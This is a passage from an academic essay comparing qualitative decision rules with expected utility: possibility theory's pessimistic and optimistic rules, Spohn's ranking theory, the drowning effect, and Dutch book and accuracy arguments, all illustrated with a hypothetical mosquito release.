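for its possible outcomes *s*, where π(*s*) is the possibility of the outcome and *u*(*s*) is its utility, both between 0 and 1. The number 1 − π(*s*) is the chooser's certainty that the outcome won't happen. An outcome therefore does little damage if it is either good or nearly impossible, and an option is only as good as its most damaging outcome. If the chooser knows nothing, every outcome has a possibility of 1, and the pessimistic value is the utility of the worst outcome. The rule is then the same as one that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the middle of the twentieth century.

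The optimistic value is the largest of the numbers

min{π(*s*), *u*(*s*)}

so an option is good if at least one of its outcomes is both possible and good.

*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, 2013; first presented in 1998) explains the rules with the example of a woman driving to a meeting. On one route, she will be slightly late if the road is clear and very late if there is a traffic jam. Suppose the short delay has a utility of 0.8 and the long one 0.1. The pessimistic value of the route is the median of these two utilities and her degree of certainty that the road is clear. If her certainty is 0.9, the route is worth 0.8, as if she knew the road was clear. At 0.6 it is worth 0.6, and at 0 it is worth 0.1. An optimist uses the possibility of a clear road instead of its certainty.

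The table applies both rules to the release.

| Outcome | Possibility | Utility | max{1 − π, *u*} | min{π, *u*} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: works | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F: fades out | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H: harms other species | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| R: something unlisted | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Holding off is worth 0.45 under either rule. The optimistic value of releasing is 1, so an optimistic agency releases the mosquitoes. The pessimistic value is 0.4, the smallest number in the fourth column, so a pessimistic agency holds off. If the pessimistic agency leaves R out, the smallest number is 0.5, so it releases them. Leaving R out has the same effect as giving it a possibility of 0, which is hard to justify for an outcome that nobody has described.

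The 0.4 comes from R's possibility. The utility of R could be anything up to 0.4 without changing the result, and the agency would release the mosquitoes only if R's utility were above 0.45 or its possibility below 0.55. The pessimistic rule therefore demands less than expected utility does. The agency needs to judge whether an unlisted outcome would be better or worse than holding off, but not by how much. (Guo's passive chooser uses the same formula to find R, but then values the release at R's utility of 0.)

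### The axioms behind the rules

Savage derived expected utility from conditions on a person's preferences, and Dubois and colleagues derived their rules in the same way. They had to give up Savage's best-known condition, the sure-thing principle. It requires that when two options have the same result in some states of the world, a person's preference between them does not depend on what that result is.

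The pessimistic rule violates this principle. For example, collecting genetic samples is free and raises the utility of F from 0.5 to 0.9. If R has a utility of 0, the release is worth 0.4 with or without the samples, so the agency is indifferent to collecting them. If R had a utility of 1, the release would be worth 0.7 with the samples and 0.5 without them, so the agency would want to collect them. Changing a result that both options share can create or remove a preference, but it can't reverse one.

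Dubois and colleagues kept three weaker requirements: the person can rank all the options consistently, she isn't indifferent among all outcomes, and improving a result never makes an option worse. They then added conditions that express pessimism or optimism. Under one form of the pessimism condition, a person who would gain from improving an option's results in some states must gain nothing from improving its results only in the other states. The agency would gain from making R harmless, for example, so it must gain nothing from improving W, F or H while R stays as it is. For an optimist, if worsening the results in some states makes an option worse, worsening the results only in the other states must not make it worse.

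Dubois and colleagues also give the pessimism condition in an equivalent form that is easier to question. Suppose a person prefers both option A and option B to option C, and a fourth option always gives the worse of A's and B's results. The condition requires her to prefer the fourth option to C as well. Their numerical example shows that expected utility violates even a restricted version of this condition. A pays 1,000 with a probability of 0.93 and 2 otherwise, B pays 10 for certain, and C pays 3 with a probability of 0.93 and 100 otherwise. The average payments are 930.14, 10 and 9.79, so someone who maximises the average prefers both A and B to C. The fourth option pays 10 with a probability of 0.93 and 2 otherwise, an average of 9.44, so she prefers C to it.

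It is hard to see why a rational person should always accept this condition, because the combined option has the faults of both A and B.

 Spohn complains that theorists have produced many such sets of axioms with little argument about which of them rationality requires.

### Putting possibility and utility on one scale

The rules compare degrees of certainty with utilities, so both must be on the same scale. For example, the pessimistic agency holds off because its certainty that nothing unlisted will happen (0.4) is less than the utility of holding off (0.45).

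Preferences can give this comparison a meaning. A bet could give the agency the best outcome unless something unlisted happens, and the worst if it does. For a pessimist, the value of this bet equals the degree of certainty that nothing unlisted will happen. If the agency prefers holding off to taking the bet, then holding off ranks above that degree of certainty. But in the release example, the agency never made this choice. Its 0.45 came from a lottery with known probabilities, and its 0.4 came from a judgement of surprise. Until it compares holding off with the bet directly, the gap between the two numbers means little.

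*Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 2013) shows how much depends on this comparison. A person chooses between two options when there are two possible states, the likelier with a possibility of 1 and the other with 0.5. The first option gives the best of four results in the likelier state and the worst in the other. The second gives the second-best result in the likelier state and the third-best in the other. The table uses two sets of utilities that rank the four results in the same order.

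| Utilities, from best to worst | Pessimistic value of first option | Pessimistic value of second option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | First |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Second |

The person is certain to degree 0.5 that the less likely state won't occur. In the first row, all the utilities are below 0.5, so the less likely state has no effect on the choice. In the second row, all the utilities are above 0.5, so that state counts in full. The order of the results and the order of the states are therefore not enough to determine the choice, even under a rule that uses only minimums and maximums.

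### Expected utility with limits on probability

If the agency treats its possibilities as upper limits on probability, the expected utility of releasing ranges from 0.30 to 1 across the credal set. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez, 2012) describes a direct way to calculate the lower end, called a Choquet integral. The agency divides the utility into steps, multiplies each step by the lowest probability of reaching it, and adds the results. It gets at least 0.5 if W or F happens, which has a probability of at least 0.4. It gets the remaining 0.5 only if W happens, which has a probability of at least 0.2. The lowest expected utility is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30.

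An agency that compares options by their lowest expected utility holds off, because releasing the mosquitoes scores 0.30 and holding off scores 0.45. Raising R's payoff from 0 to 0.5 would increase the lowest expected utility of release to 0.45, and raising it further would have no effect, so even a very good unlisted outcome could only produce a tie. The result depends mainly on the width of the probability limits, which allow W a probability as low as 0.2. An agency that used a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities would release the mosquitoes if it gave the lowest less than about 79 per cent of the weight.

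| Rule | Value of releasing | Decision | Main assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, with R | 0.4 | Hold off | R is fairly possible and worse than holding off |
| Pessimistic, without R | 0.5 | Release | The agency can ignore R |
| Optimistic | 1 | Release | The best outcome is fully possible |
| Lowest expected utility | 0.30 | Hold off | The agency should use the least favourable probabilities |
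| Exact probabilities | 0.75 | Release | R has a probability of only 0.05 |

### Choosing from two orderings alone

The agency could avoid the common scale by comparing the options state by state. Fargier and Perny study a rule of this kind, which others had proposed earlier. Under this rule, the agency prefers one option to another if the set of states where the first does at least as well as the second is more plausible than the set where the second does at least as well as the first. The agency needs to order the results, and to order sets of states by plausibility, but it never has to compare a result with a state.

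Releasing the mosquitoes is better than holding off if W or F happens, which has a possibility of 1, and worse if H or R happens, which has a possibility of 0.6. The agency therefore releases them. It would do so no matter how bad H and R were, as long as both were less possible than W. If R were also fully possible, the rule would produce a tie, no matter how good W was.

With probabilities, the rule's preferences can even form a cycle. Suppose three states are equally probable, and three options give the following results, where 3 is best.

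| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B in states 1 and 2, B beats C in states 1 and 3, and C beats A in states 2 and 3. This is Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox, with states in place of voters. Degrees of possibility prevent such cycles of strict preference, though a person can still be indifferent between A and B and between B and C while preferring A to C.

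Fargier and Perny prove that, under mild assumptions, anyone who chooses between two options only by which does better in each state must use a rule of this voting type. With Dubois and Prade, they showed in *Qualitative decision theory* (2002) that such a purely ordinal method conflicts with representing uncertainty by probabilities and leads to something like possibility theory instead. But the resulting rules often leave the choice undecided, or make it risky by considering only the most plausible states. A survey by Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues, *Decision, Non-monotonic reasoning, possibilistic logic*, calls the approach "ineffective for practical decision".

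This result is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to use Shackle's degrees of surprise only as a ranking, because the agency also has to say how possibility compares with utility.

### The drowning effect

Even with a common scale, one extreme outcome can hide every other difference between two options, which researchers call the drowning effect. Shackle's rule made the agency indifferent between the original release and an improved one, in which genetic samples raised F to 0.9 and protecting the species at risk raised H to 0.4. The pessimistic and optimistic values don't distinguish the two releases either, because R keeps the pessimistic value at 0.4 and W keeps the optimistic value at 1.

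The effect is strongest when a bad outcome is fully possible. If R had a possibility of 1, the pessimistic value of releasing would be 0, the same as the value of causing H for certain. The agency would then be indifferent between releasing the mosquitoes and deliberately harming other species. Giang and Shenoy, in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, consider such indifference unreasonable because one option might still produce the best result.

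In *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, Fargier and Sabbadin (2003) found a way to break such ties. In the pessimistic version, the chooser keeps two numbers for each outcome, its utility and her certainty that it won't happen. She ranks outcomes by the larger number, and by the smaller one if the larger numbers are equal. She then compares the two options' worst outcomes, then their second worst, and so on.

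| Outcome | Original release | Improved release |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0 |
| F | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.2 |
| H | 0.7, 0 | 0.7, 0.4 |
| W | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The two releases tie because R is the worst outcome of both. The second worst is F at 0.5 for the original release and H at 0.7 for the improved one, so the improved release wins. If the agency had only protected the species at risk, the smaller number for H would have broken the tie.

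Expected utility can reproduce this repair. A simplified version gives an outcome a penalty of 1,000 if its larger number is 0.4, 100 if it is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.7, 1 if it is 0.9 and 0 if it is 1. The original release has a total penalty of 1,110 and the improved one 1,011. Because each penalty is at least ten times the next and there are only four outcomes, adding the penalties gives the same answer as comparing the outcomes one at a time. Fargier and Sabbadin show that special kinds of expected utility, with widely spaced numbers, can reproduce their refined rules in full.

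The spacing only reproduces an ordering, and the factor of ten could be a hundred instead, so the repair doesn't show that the agency held probabilities all along. But it does weaken the case for abandoning expected utility, because the agency has to return to the form of expected utility to avoid being indifferent to free improvements. The repair also never overturns a decision that the original rule made. The improved release still loses to holding off, because 0.4 is less than 0.45, and no benefit in W, F or H could change that.

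### Giang and Shenoy's utilities for ranks

Ranks can be added as well as compared by taking minimums, so a decision rule for ranks can follow expected utility more closely. Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs*, a paper from 2000, started from von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility by comparison with lotteries, the same method that gave holding off its 0.45.

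Giang and Shenoy replace the probabilities in these lotteries with ranks. They give each outcome a pair of numbers, the ranks of the best and worst results in a lottery that the chooser finds equally good. An outcome with the pair (0, 3) is as good to her as believing with firmness 3 that she will get the best result. The pair (2, 0) is equivalent to believing with firmness 2 that she will get the worst, and (0, 0) to suspending judgement between the two. Subtracting the first number from the second gives a single utility, here 3, −2 and 0.

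To value an option, she adds each outcome's rank to both numbers in its pair, then takes the smallest first number and the smallest second number. This is expected utility with addition in place of multiplication and the minimum in place of addition, the same substitutions that turn the rules for probabilities into those for ranks. Giang and Shenoy prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy six axioms, modelled on von Neumann and Morgenstern's, must value options this way.

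Spohn illustrates the theory with an academic who has a moderately satisfying job with tenure and is offered an exciting research post without it. If she does well there, she will get tenure after five years, which is the best result. If not, she will have to look for another job, which is the worst. Suppose her present job has the pair (0, 0). If she believes with firmness 3 that she would succeed, failure has rank 3 and the offer has the pair (0, 3), so she should accept it. She should decline it if she believes she would fail, and may do either if she has no opinion.

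Her present employer then offers her a chance of promotion, which she values at (0, 2). If she believes with firmness 5 that she would get it, staying is worth the smaller of 2 and 5, which is 2. She should still take the new post, because 3 is more than 2. If the promotion were worth 4 to her, staying would be worth 4 and she should stay.

Spohn finds this advice plausible, and it does weigh beliefs against desires, but only coarsely. Once she believes with firmness 2 that she will get a promotion worth 2, greater confidence adds nothing. The drowning effect therefore occurs here too, since she is indifferent between a promotion she firmly expects and one that is guaranteed.

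For the release, suppose F has the pair (0, 0) and holding off has the slightly worse pair (1, 0). H and R are both the worst result.

| Outcome | Rank | Pair | Pair plus rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: works | 0 | (0, ∞) | (0, ∞) |
| F: fades out | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| H: harms other species | 4 | (∞, 0) | (∞, 4) |
| R: something unlisted | 2 | (∞, 0) | (∞, 2) |
| Releasing | | | (0, 1) |

Releasing has a utility of 1 and holding off has −1, so the agency releases the mosquitoes. R does not affect this result, because its 2 is larger than F's 1.

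This changes if the agency imagines R as a catastrophe far worse than H. R is then the only worst result, so everything else rates higher by comparison. Suppose F moves to (0, 4), holding off to (0, 3) and H to (0, 1). Releasing is now worth (0, 2), because of R, and the agency holds off. Its ranks are the same as before, so its decision changed because of the payoff it gives to an outcome that nobody has described.

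Giang and Shenoy give the example of a woman who wants to build a house in an earthquake zone. She ranks 13 intensities of earthquake, from none to total destruction, and believes with firmness 1 that one of intensity 4 will occur while she owns the house. Her situation is worth (1, 0), which is between the values of an earthquake of intensity 3 and one of intensity 4, and they conclude that she should build a house that can survive intensity 4. Wald's rule would make her plan for total destruction, which they consider unrealistic. But in this case their rule gives stronger earthquakes no weight. An engineer who used probabilities would include the damage from intensities 5 to 12, weighted by the chance of each, and might well recommend a stronger house.

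Giang and Shenoy also show that their rule agrees with expected utility if ranks and utilities stand for orders of magnitude. With powers of ten, rank 0 covers every probability from 0.1 to 1, and rank 1 covers those from 0.01 up to 0.1. The agreement is loose because the rule treats a 10 per cent chance of disaster the same as a 90 per cent chance.

In their later paper, Giang and Shenoy translated the theory into possibility theory and found that the pessimistic and optimistic rules were special cases. They saw it as an advantage that a chooser no longer has to classify herself as a pessimist or an optimist. In *Lexicographic Combinations of Preference Relations in the Context of Possibilistic Decision Theory*, Godo and Zapico proved that, when the utilities are suitably linked, the translated rule ranks options by one of the two older rules and breaks ties with the other. It can therefore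 separate more options than either rule alone, but it can't separate options that tie under both.

### Several decisions in a row

The release is a single decision, but an agency might first have to decide whether to build a breeding station or run a trial. *Towards qualitative approaches to multi-stage decision making* (Sabbadin, Fargier and Lang, 1998) extended the pessimistic rule to sequences of decisions. It uses a possibilistic version of a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads to a new state and the next choice depends only on that state. The chooser starts with the last decision, finds the best action for each possible state, and works backwards.

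Working backwards is much faster than comparing every complete plan, because the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the decision tree. But it requires that a choice that is best at a later stage is also part of a best plan at the start. Fargier and colleagues show that the pessimistic and optimistic rules meet this requirement, while the lowest expected utility rule does not.

The problem arises in an invented example where the agency must first build a breeding station. The possibility that insects escape from it and cause the worst outcome is 0.6. If none escape, the agency can stop there, for a utility of 0.45, or go on to a release, which has a possibility of 1 for the best outcome and 0.6 for the worst. At that point, the lowest expected utility of the release is 0.4, so the agency would stop.

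At the start, the best outcome or the 0.45 is certain only to degree 0.4, because insects might escape. The plan to stop is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. If the agency plans to release the insects, the worst outcome can happen in two ways, each with a possibility of 0.6. Possibilities don't add up, so the worst outcome still has a possibility of 0.6 and the plan is worth 0.4. The agency would therefore plan to release the insects, then change its mind after learning only that the first stage had gone as hoped.

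Under the pessimistic rule, both plans are worth 0.4 at the start, so stopping later is consistent with a best plan. The agency avoids the reversal only because the danger of an escape gives both plans the same value despite their difference. Fargier and colleagues prove that finding the best plan by lowest expected utility is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

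The drowning effect is worse in long sequences of decisions, where one bad possibility at any stage can make many plans look equal. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues address this in *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* by extending the method of breaking ties outcome by outcome to decisions in several stages.

### How far the theories have developed

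In 2017 Spohn complained that the alternatives to expected utility were still only formal possibilities. Their inventors had proved theorems about preferences but worked through few examples, and he could not see how to apply these alternatives to the complex problems in textbooks on statistics or planning. Game theory seemed even harder to reconstruct, because players often do best by choosing at random with certain probabilities, and it was unclear what could replace those probabilities.

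For possibility theory, the complaint was too sweeping even then, because researchers had been working on planning in several stages for almost twenty years. Also in 2017, Nahla Ben Amor, Fargier and Sabbadin defined a possibilistic counterpart to equilibria with random choices, for games in which players can only rank the results, and proved that every such game has one. In *Egalitarian Collective Decision Making under Qualitative Possibilistic Uncertainty*, Ben Amor, Essghaier and Fargier examine four rules for group decisions that give priority to the worst-off member. They find that such rules can avoid a common difficulty, in which the group's decision depends on whether it combines its members' utilities before or after it accounts for uncertainty. These results mostly concern the properties of rules and algorithms, and do not show that the rules lead to better decisions in practice.

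Ranking theory offers fewer decision rules. Judea Pearl and others suggested some based on ranks in the 1990s, but did not derive them from axioms. Spohn (2025), in *Rank-based decision theory and conditional deontic logic*, calls Giang and Shenoy's theory the only proposal so far, which is slightly too strong given this earlier work. He modifies their theory to connect it with deontic logic, the study of statements about what someone ought to do under given conditions, and hopes it will be useful in legal theory. That use would suit a theory of firm beliefs, because laws often state what people must do if certain facts hold. But the theory would not give the agency a way to weigh many small chances of harm against a likely benefit.

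## Whether it is irrational to depart from probability

Some defenders of probability go beyond drawbacks such as the drowning effect and argue that it is irrational to use the rival theories at all. Lindley (1987) argues in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty, and that it can do anything fuzzy logic or belief functions can do, and do it better. The usual arguments for this view hold that a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets she is sure to lose, be less accurate than she could have been, or have irrational preferences.

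### Betting at possibility prices

Suppose a bookmaker deals in tickets on the four outcomes of the mosquito release. Each ticket pays £100 if its outcome happens, and all are void if the agency never releases the insects. One of the scientists treats her degrees of possibility as fair prices, at which she will buy or sell. She therefore pays £100 for a ticket on W (the change works), £80 for F (it fades out), £30 for H (it harms other species) and £60 for R (something unlisted happens). She spends £270 and gets £100 back, because exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses £170 whichever outcome happens.

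She also loses money if she prices the tickets by degrees of necessity. W has a necessity of 0.2 and the other three outcomes have 0, so the bookmaker buys all four tickets from her for £20 and collects £100.

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. De Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone whose fair prices break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one, and others later proved that anyone whose prices obey the rules is not.

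Huber divides the argument into three premises. The first links degrees of belief to the prices a person considers fair, the second says that it is a defect to accept bets that together guarantee a loss, and the third is the theorem. The first premise is the weak point, because the conclusion follows only if degrees of belief are identical to fair prices, and Huber gives examples where the two differ. A woman might bet €5 at even odds that tomorrow will be sunny, but refuse to risk €100,000 on it to win €900,000, because losing would ruin her. Ramsey avoided this problem by using utilities instead of money.

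A more careful version of the argument doesn't depend on a bookmaker. The scientist thinks £270 is a fair price for four tickets that she knows are worth exactly £100 together, so her opinions about fair prices conflict even if nobody offers her a bet. Her valuation of the tickets is inconsistent, but this doesn't show that her beliefs about mosquitoes contradict one another.

### Possibilities as limits on prices

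The scientist can avoid the loss by setting two prices for each ticket, one for buying and one for selling. The statistician Peter Walley built a general theory of uncertainty on such pairs of prices, and in 1999 Gert de Cooman and Dirk Aeyels showed that possibility measures fit into it. Possibility gives the lowest price at which she will sell, and necessity gives the highest at which she will buy.

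| Ticket | Buys at up to | Sells at no less than |
|---|---|---|
| W: works | £20 | £100 |
| F: fades out | £0 | £80 |
| H: harms other species | £0 | £30 |
| R: something unlisted | £0 | £60 |
| Not H | £70 | £100 |

No bookmaker can now guarantee her a loss, because she can't lose on any ticket if W happens. W has a possibility of 1, so she charges at least £100 for any ticket that pays out if W happens. She pays nothing for a ticket that would be worthless if W happens, because the event it bets on has a necessity of 0. The same proof works for every possibility measure, since at least one outcome must be fully possible.

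The drawback of this safety is that she refuses many bets. She won't pay £50 for a ticket on W, although it would be a bargain at the scientists' original probability of 0.60. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that such refusals can be irrational too. Suppose someone offers her a ticket on F for £10 and then a ticket on "not F" for £25. She turns down both, because her buying prices are £0 and £20. Buying both would have cost £35 and paid £100 for certain.

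If she knows that both offers are coming, though, she can treat them as a pair and buy both, so she misses the gain only if she judges each separately. Avoiding sure loss therefore doesn't require a single price for each ticket, the assumption that would make her degrees probabilities. A subjectivist can still object that the gap between £20 and £100 is a poor guide to action, but this objection concerns usefulness rather than rationality.

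### Beliefs that are not prices

Shackle's degrees of surprise and Spohn's ranks are not prices, so the Dutch book argument applies to them only if a person has to derive betting prices from them when she acts.

Philippe Smets accepted that she does. In his theory, as Huber describes it, people hold their beliefs on one level, where the rules of Dempster–Shafer theory apply, and convert them into probabilities on another when they have to bet. Dividing the weight of evidence equally gave the agency betting probabilities of 0.475 for W and 0.275 for F. Together with the probabilities for R and H, these sum to 1, so no bookmaker can exploit the agency today. With these probabilities, releasing the mosquitoes has an expected utility of about 0.61, compared with 0.45 for holding off.

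The agency can still lose for certain if it bets both before and after learning something. Suppose it may soon learn whether the change is working. If it isn't, ordinary conditioning of today's betting probabilities would raise F to 0.275/0.525, or about 0.524. But the agency updates its evidence first and then divides the weights again, which gives F 0.5625. A bookmaker who knows this makes three trades:

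- Today he buys a ticket on F from the agency for £52.38, on the condition that the sale is void if the change works.
- Today he also pays the agency £1.90 for a ticket that pays £4 if the change works.
- If the change isn't working, he sells the ticket on F back to the agency for £56.25.

The agency loses £2.10 if the change works and £1.97 if it doesn't. David Lewis and Paul Teller used this kind of scheme to argue that everyone should update by ordinary conditioning. Their argument is a fair objection to using Smets's two levels repeatedly, but it doesn't apply to an agency that decides once and makes no further bets.

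### Accuracy instead of money

Betting arguments involve money and bookmakers, which seem irrelevant to whether someone's beliefs are reasonable. Other arguments replace the loss of money with a penalty for being far from the truth. In 1982 Lindley imagined giving a person a penalty for each degree of belief she states, based on the number and on whether the statement proves true, and then adding up the penalties. He proved, under some technical conditions, that if her degrees can't be turned into probabilities by a change of scale, other degrees would have given her a lower total penalty whichever statements proved true.

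The best-known penalty is the squared distance from the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The table shows this penalty for the possibilities of the four outcomes and for the scientists' original probabilities.

| What happens | Penalty for the possibilities | Penalty for the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| W: works | 1.09 | 0.26 |
| F: fades out | 1.49 | 0.86 |
| H: harms other species | 2.49 | 1.36 |
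| R: something unlisted | 1.89 | 1.36 |

The probabilities do better in every row. Lindley thought his theorem excluded the other methods then in use, but Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers, in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, showed that it excludes fewer of them. They recast the problem as a game and found that, when penalties are added together, "decomposable" measures like those in fuzzy logic pass the test. In a decomposable measure, the degree of "A or B", for exclusive A and B, depends only on the degrees of A and B.

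For example, someone could square the two degrees, add them and take the square root, so that 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.5. Her degrees aren't additive, but their squares are, so she is using probabilities on another scale.

This answer corrects a careless reading of Lindley, but a change of scale can't reconcile probability with the rule that "A or B" has the larger of the two possibilities. In the release example, W and the full list of outcomes both have a possibility of 1, so any change of scale must give them the same probability. The full list must have a probability of 1, so W would become certain, and the agency's doubts about F, H and R would disappear.

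James Joyce, an American philosopher, gave the accuracy argument its most influential form in 1998. He set out conditions that a measure of distance from the truth should meet, and proved that for any degrees that break the rules of probability, some set of probabilities is closer to the truth whichever outcome happens. The result depends on those conditions. If we measure error by plain distance instead of squared distance, a person who gives each of the four outcomes 0.25 has a total error of 1.5 whatever happens, while a person who gives all four 0 has an error of only 1. Joyce's conditions exclude plain distance, but someone who doubts probability can ask for a reason to exclude it that doesn't already favour probability. *Scoring rules*, a chapter on this literature, concludes that nobody can show from accuracy alone that degrees must follow the rules of probability.

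Alan Hájek objected that only one outcome will happen, so a person should care about being accurate in the actual world, even if her degrees are incoherent. For instance, being rightly confident that jumping off the Eiffel Tower is unsafe is better than having coherent degrees and being wrong about it. This objection might seem to suit one-time decisions. Huber (2006), in *The Consistency Argument for Ranking Functions*, replies that the person doesn't know which world is actual and can only go by her own degrees. The reply is sound, and it applies to one-time decisions too.

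A better answer for possibility theory is that its degrees are not estimates of truth. A scientist who gives F a possibility of 0.8 means that she sees few obstacles to it, not that she thinks it is nearly true. Someone who knows nothing and gives every outcome a possibility of 1 gets a squared penalty of 3 whatever happens, even though she has made no claim that could turn out false. The reply to the Dutch book argument is similar, and the betting and scoring arguments are closely related mathematically. Nau's *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* uses a single geometrical tool, the separating hyperplane, to unify results about both. A theory whose degrees are neither betting prices nor estimates of truth can therefore escape both arguments in the same way.

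### Consistent beliefs as the aim

Escaping an argument for probability doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt ranks. Huber offers one modelled on the Dutch book argument, in which a person who breaks the rules fails logically instead of losing money. He measures a person's disbelief by counting informants, as in the Madrid example, and proves that these numbers obey the rules for ranks if and only if her beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them, both now and after any news she might receive.

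Suppose it would take two informants to end the agency's disbelief in F and two to end its disbelief in R, but only one to end its disbelief in "F or R". This breaks the rule for "or". After one informant reports that F or R will happen, the agency still believes that F won't happen and that R won't happen, but no longer believes that neither will happen.

A subjectivist can accept the theorem and deny that this is a fault. If small doubts add up, a person may reasonably be sure of each of two things and less sure that both are true, as the lottery paradox suggests. Huber thinks the defect lies in having such beliefs knowingly, and that merely having them is probably not a defect. In his later survey, he presents the argument as advice to people whose goal is to have only true beliefs and, within that limit, as many as possible.

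Huber's argument supports ranks for someone who wants to avoid every error, but not everyone has this goal. In the 1,000-ticket lottery, a person who believes of each ticket that it will lose has 999 true beliefs and one false one, while someone who uses ranks and suspends judgement about every ticket has none of these beliefs. If a person would accept the one error to have the 999 truths, the argument gives them no reason to prefer ranks. Possibility theory has even less support of this kind. In his earlier survey, Huber knew of no argument that degrees of belief should obey its rules in particular.

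### An accuracy argument for ranks

Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy proposed a way to score beliefs that also applies to ranks, even though ranks aren't measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The score depends only on which propositions a person considers more credible than others. She gets a penalty of 2 if she considers a false proposition more credible than a true one, and 1 if she considers them equally credible.

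In the release example, F has rank 1 and R has rank 2, so "F or R" also has rank 1, and the agency considers F and "F or R" equally credible. If R happens, the agency incurs a penalty of 1 for this tie. Considering "F or R" slightly more credible than F would have avoided that penalty without increasing the penalty under any other outcome, so ranks are needlessly inaccurate by this measure.

Raidl and Spohn (2020), in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*, respond with a different measure of accuracy. They reward a person for considering a truth more credible than a falsehood, and neither reward nor punish ties. They compare only orderings that rank the single outcomes the same way, because accuracy shouldn't determine which outcome is most credible. An ordering should first make as few wrong comparisons as possible in as many outcomes as possible, and then as many right comparisons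 as possible in those outcomes. It should then do the same for the remaining outcomes.

Raidl and Spohn also count certain pairs of judgements as flawed. Suppose the agency considers F less credible than "F or R", and R less credible than "F or R". The first judgement is right only if R happens and the second only if F happens, so they can't both be right. Since W is more credible than either outcome, and would make neither judgement right, they count the pair as flawed. With this addition they prove that, for a finite list of outcomes, the best orderings are exactly those that ranking functions produce.

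They admit that they designed the measure with this theorem in mind, but argue that Fitelson and McCarthy's penalties also favour probability from the start, because Fitelson and McCarthy chose them to suit someone who calculates expected penalties with probabilities. They also point out that a probabilistic ordering can guarantee mistakes. If exactly one of three equally probable outcomes must occur, each is less credible than its negation, so one of these three comparisons will be wrong whatever happens. With an ordering based on ranks, there is always at least one possible outcome in which no comparison is wrong.

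Raidl and Spohn conclude that accuracy can't settle which theory is right, since each theory can have an accuracy measure that suits it. They are right that neither measure is neutral, but one is more convincing than the other. "F or R" can be true when F is false, and considering it more credible than F carries no risk of error, so it is hard to see why doing so should lower a person's accuracy score.

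### Savage's conditions

Savage's theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy his conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. It does not rely on bets at fixed prices or on penalties. To conclude from it that a rational person must have probabilities, we must also assume that every rational person satisfies the conditions and that the probabilities used to calculate her expected utility are her degrees of belief.

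The first premise is the main point of dispute. The pessimistic rule of possibility theory violates the sure-thing principle by design, so its supporters will not accept that principle as a premise. The theorem also requires the agency to have a preference between any two options that assign consequences to outcomes, including options it could never have. One such option would bring the consequences of a successful release even if the release harmed other species. For R, the agency would have to compare consequences that nobody has described. Someone who cannot make all these comparisons may have no opinion about some of them, rather than inconsistent opinions.

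The second premise is also open to question. If we halve the probability of an outcome and double the utility of everything that happens in it, their product stays the same. The same preferences therefore fit different probabilities, unless we assume that a given consequence is equally valuable in every outcome. Savage's conditions include this assumption, but we can't tell from preferences alone whether it is true.

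Violating the sure-thing principle can still cause problems. An agency that ranks plans by their lowest expected utility can abandon its own plan halfway through, as in the breeding station example. Such reversals are a good reason to want preferences that stay consistent over time, but they arise only when the decision-maker has a later choice to make.

### What coherence requires of a single choice

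Some arguments for probability do depend on repetition. A person who pays £60 each for tickets that win £100 half the time will lose about £10 per ticket in the long run, but if she buys only one, she may well come out £40 ahead. Shackle could reasonably say that the long run is irrelevant to her. He couldn't say this about the first Dutch book, because all four tickets concern the same release and a single outcome settles them. The accuracy arguments and Savage's theorem also apply to single events.

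The Dutch book needs several bets, but the agency faces only one choice between two options. Releasing the mosquitoes would be best if W were certain, and holding off would be best if H were certain. Either choice therefore fits some set of probabilities, so the agency's decision alone can't show that it is incoherent. Ramsey would have replied that coherence concerns all the choices a person is disposed to make, not just this one. That is a good reason for the agency to check its opinions against one another before it decides, but it can do this with limits on probabilities or with ranks, without inventing an exact probability for R.

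With more than two options, even a single choice can be hard to defend. Suppose the agency can fund one plan to protect other species and doesn't know whether fish or birds are at risk. One plan protects only fish, with a utility of 1 if fish are at risk and 0 if birds are. Another protects only birds, with the utilities reversed. A third partly protects both, with a utility of 0.45 in either case. If both dangers are fully possible, an agency using the pessimistic rule chooses the third plan, because each of the other two could have a utility of 0.

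No probabilities would justify this choice, because whatever the probability that fish are at risk, one of the first two plans has an expected utility of at least 0.5. The agency could also toss a fair coin between them, for an even chance of the best result whichever species is in danger. If it measured its utilities with lotteries, as it did for holding off, a utility of 0.45 means that the third plan is only as good as a 45 per cent chance of the best result, so the coin toss is better by the agency's own valuation.

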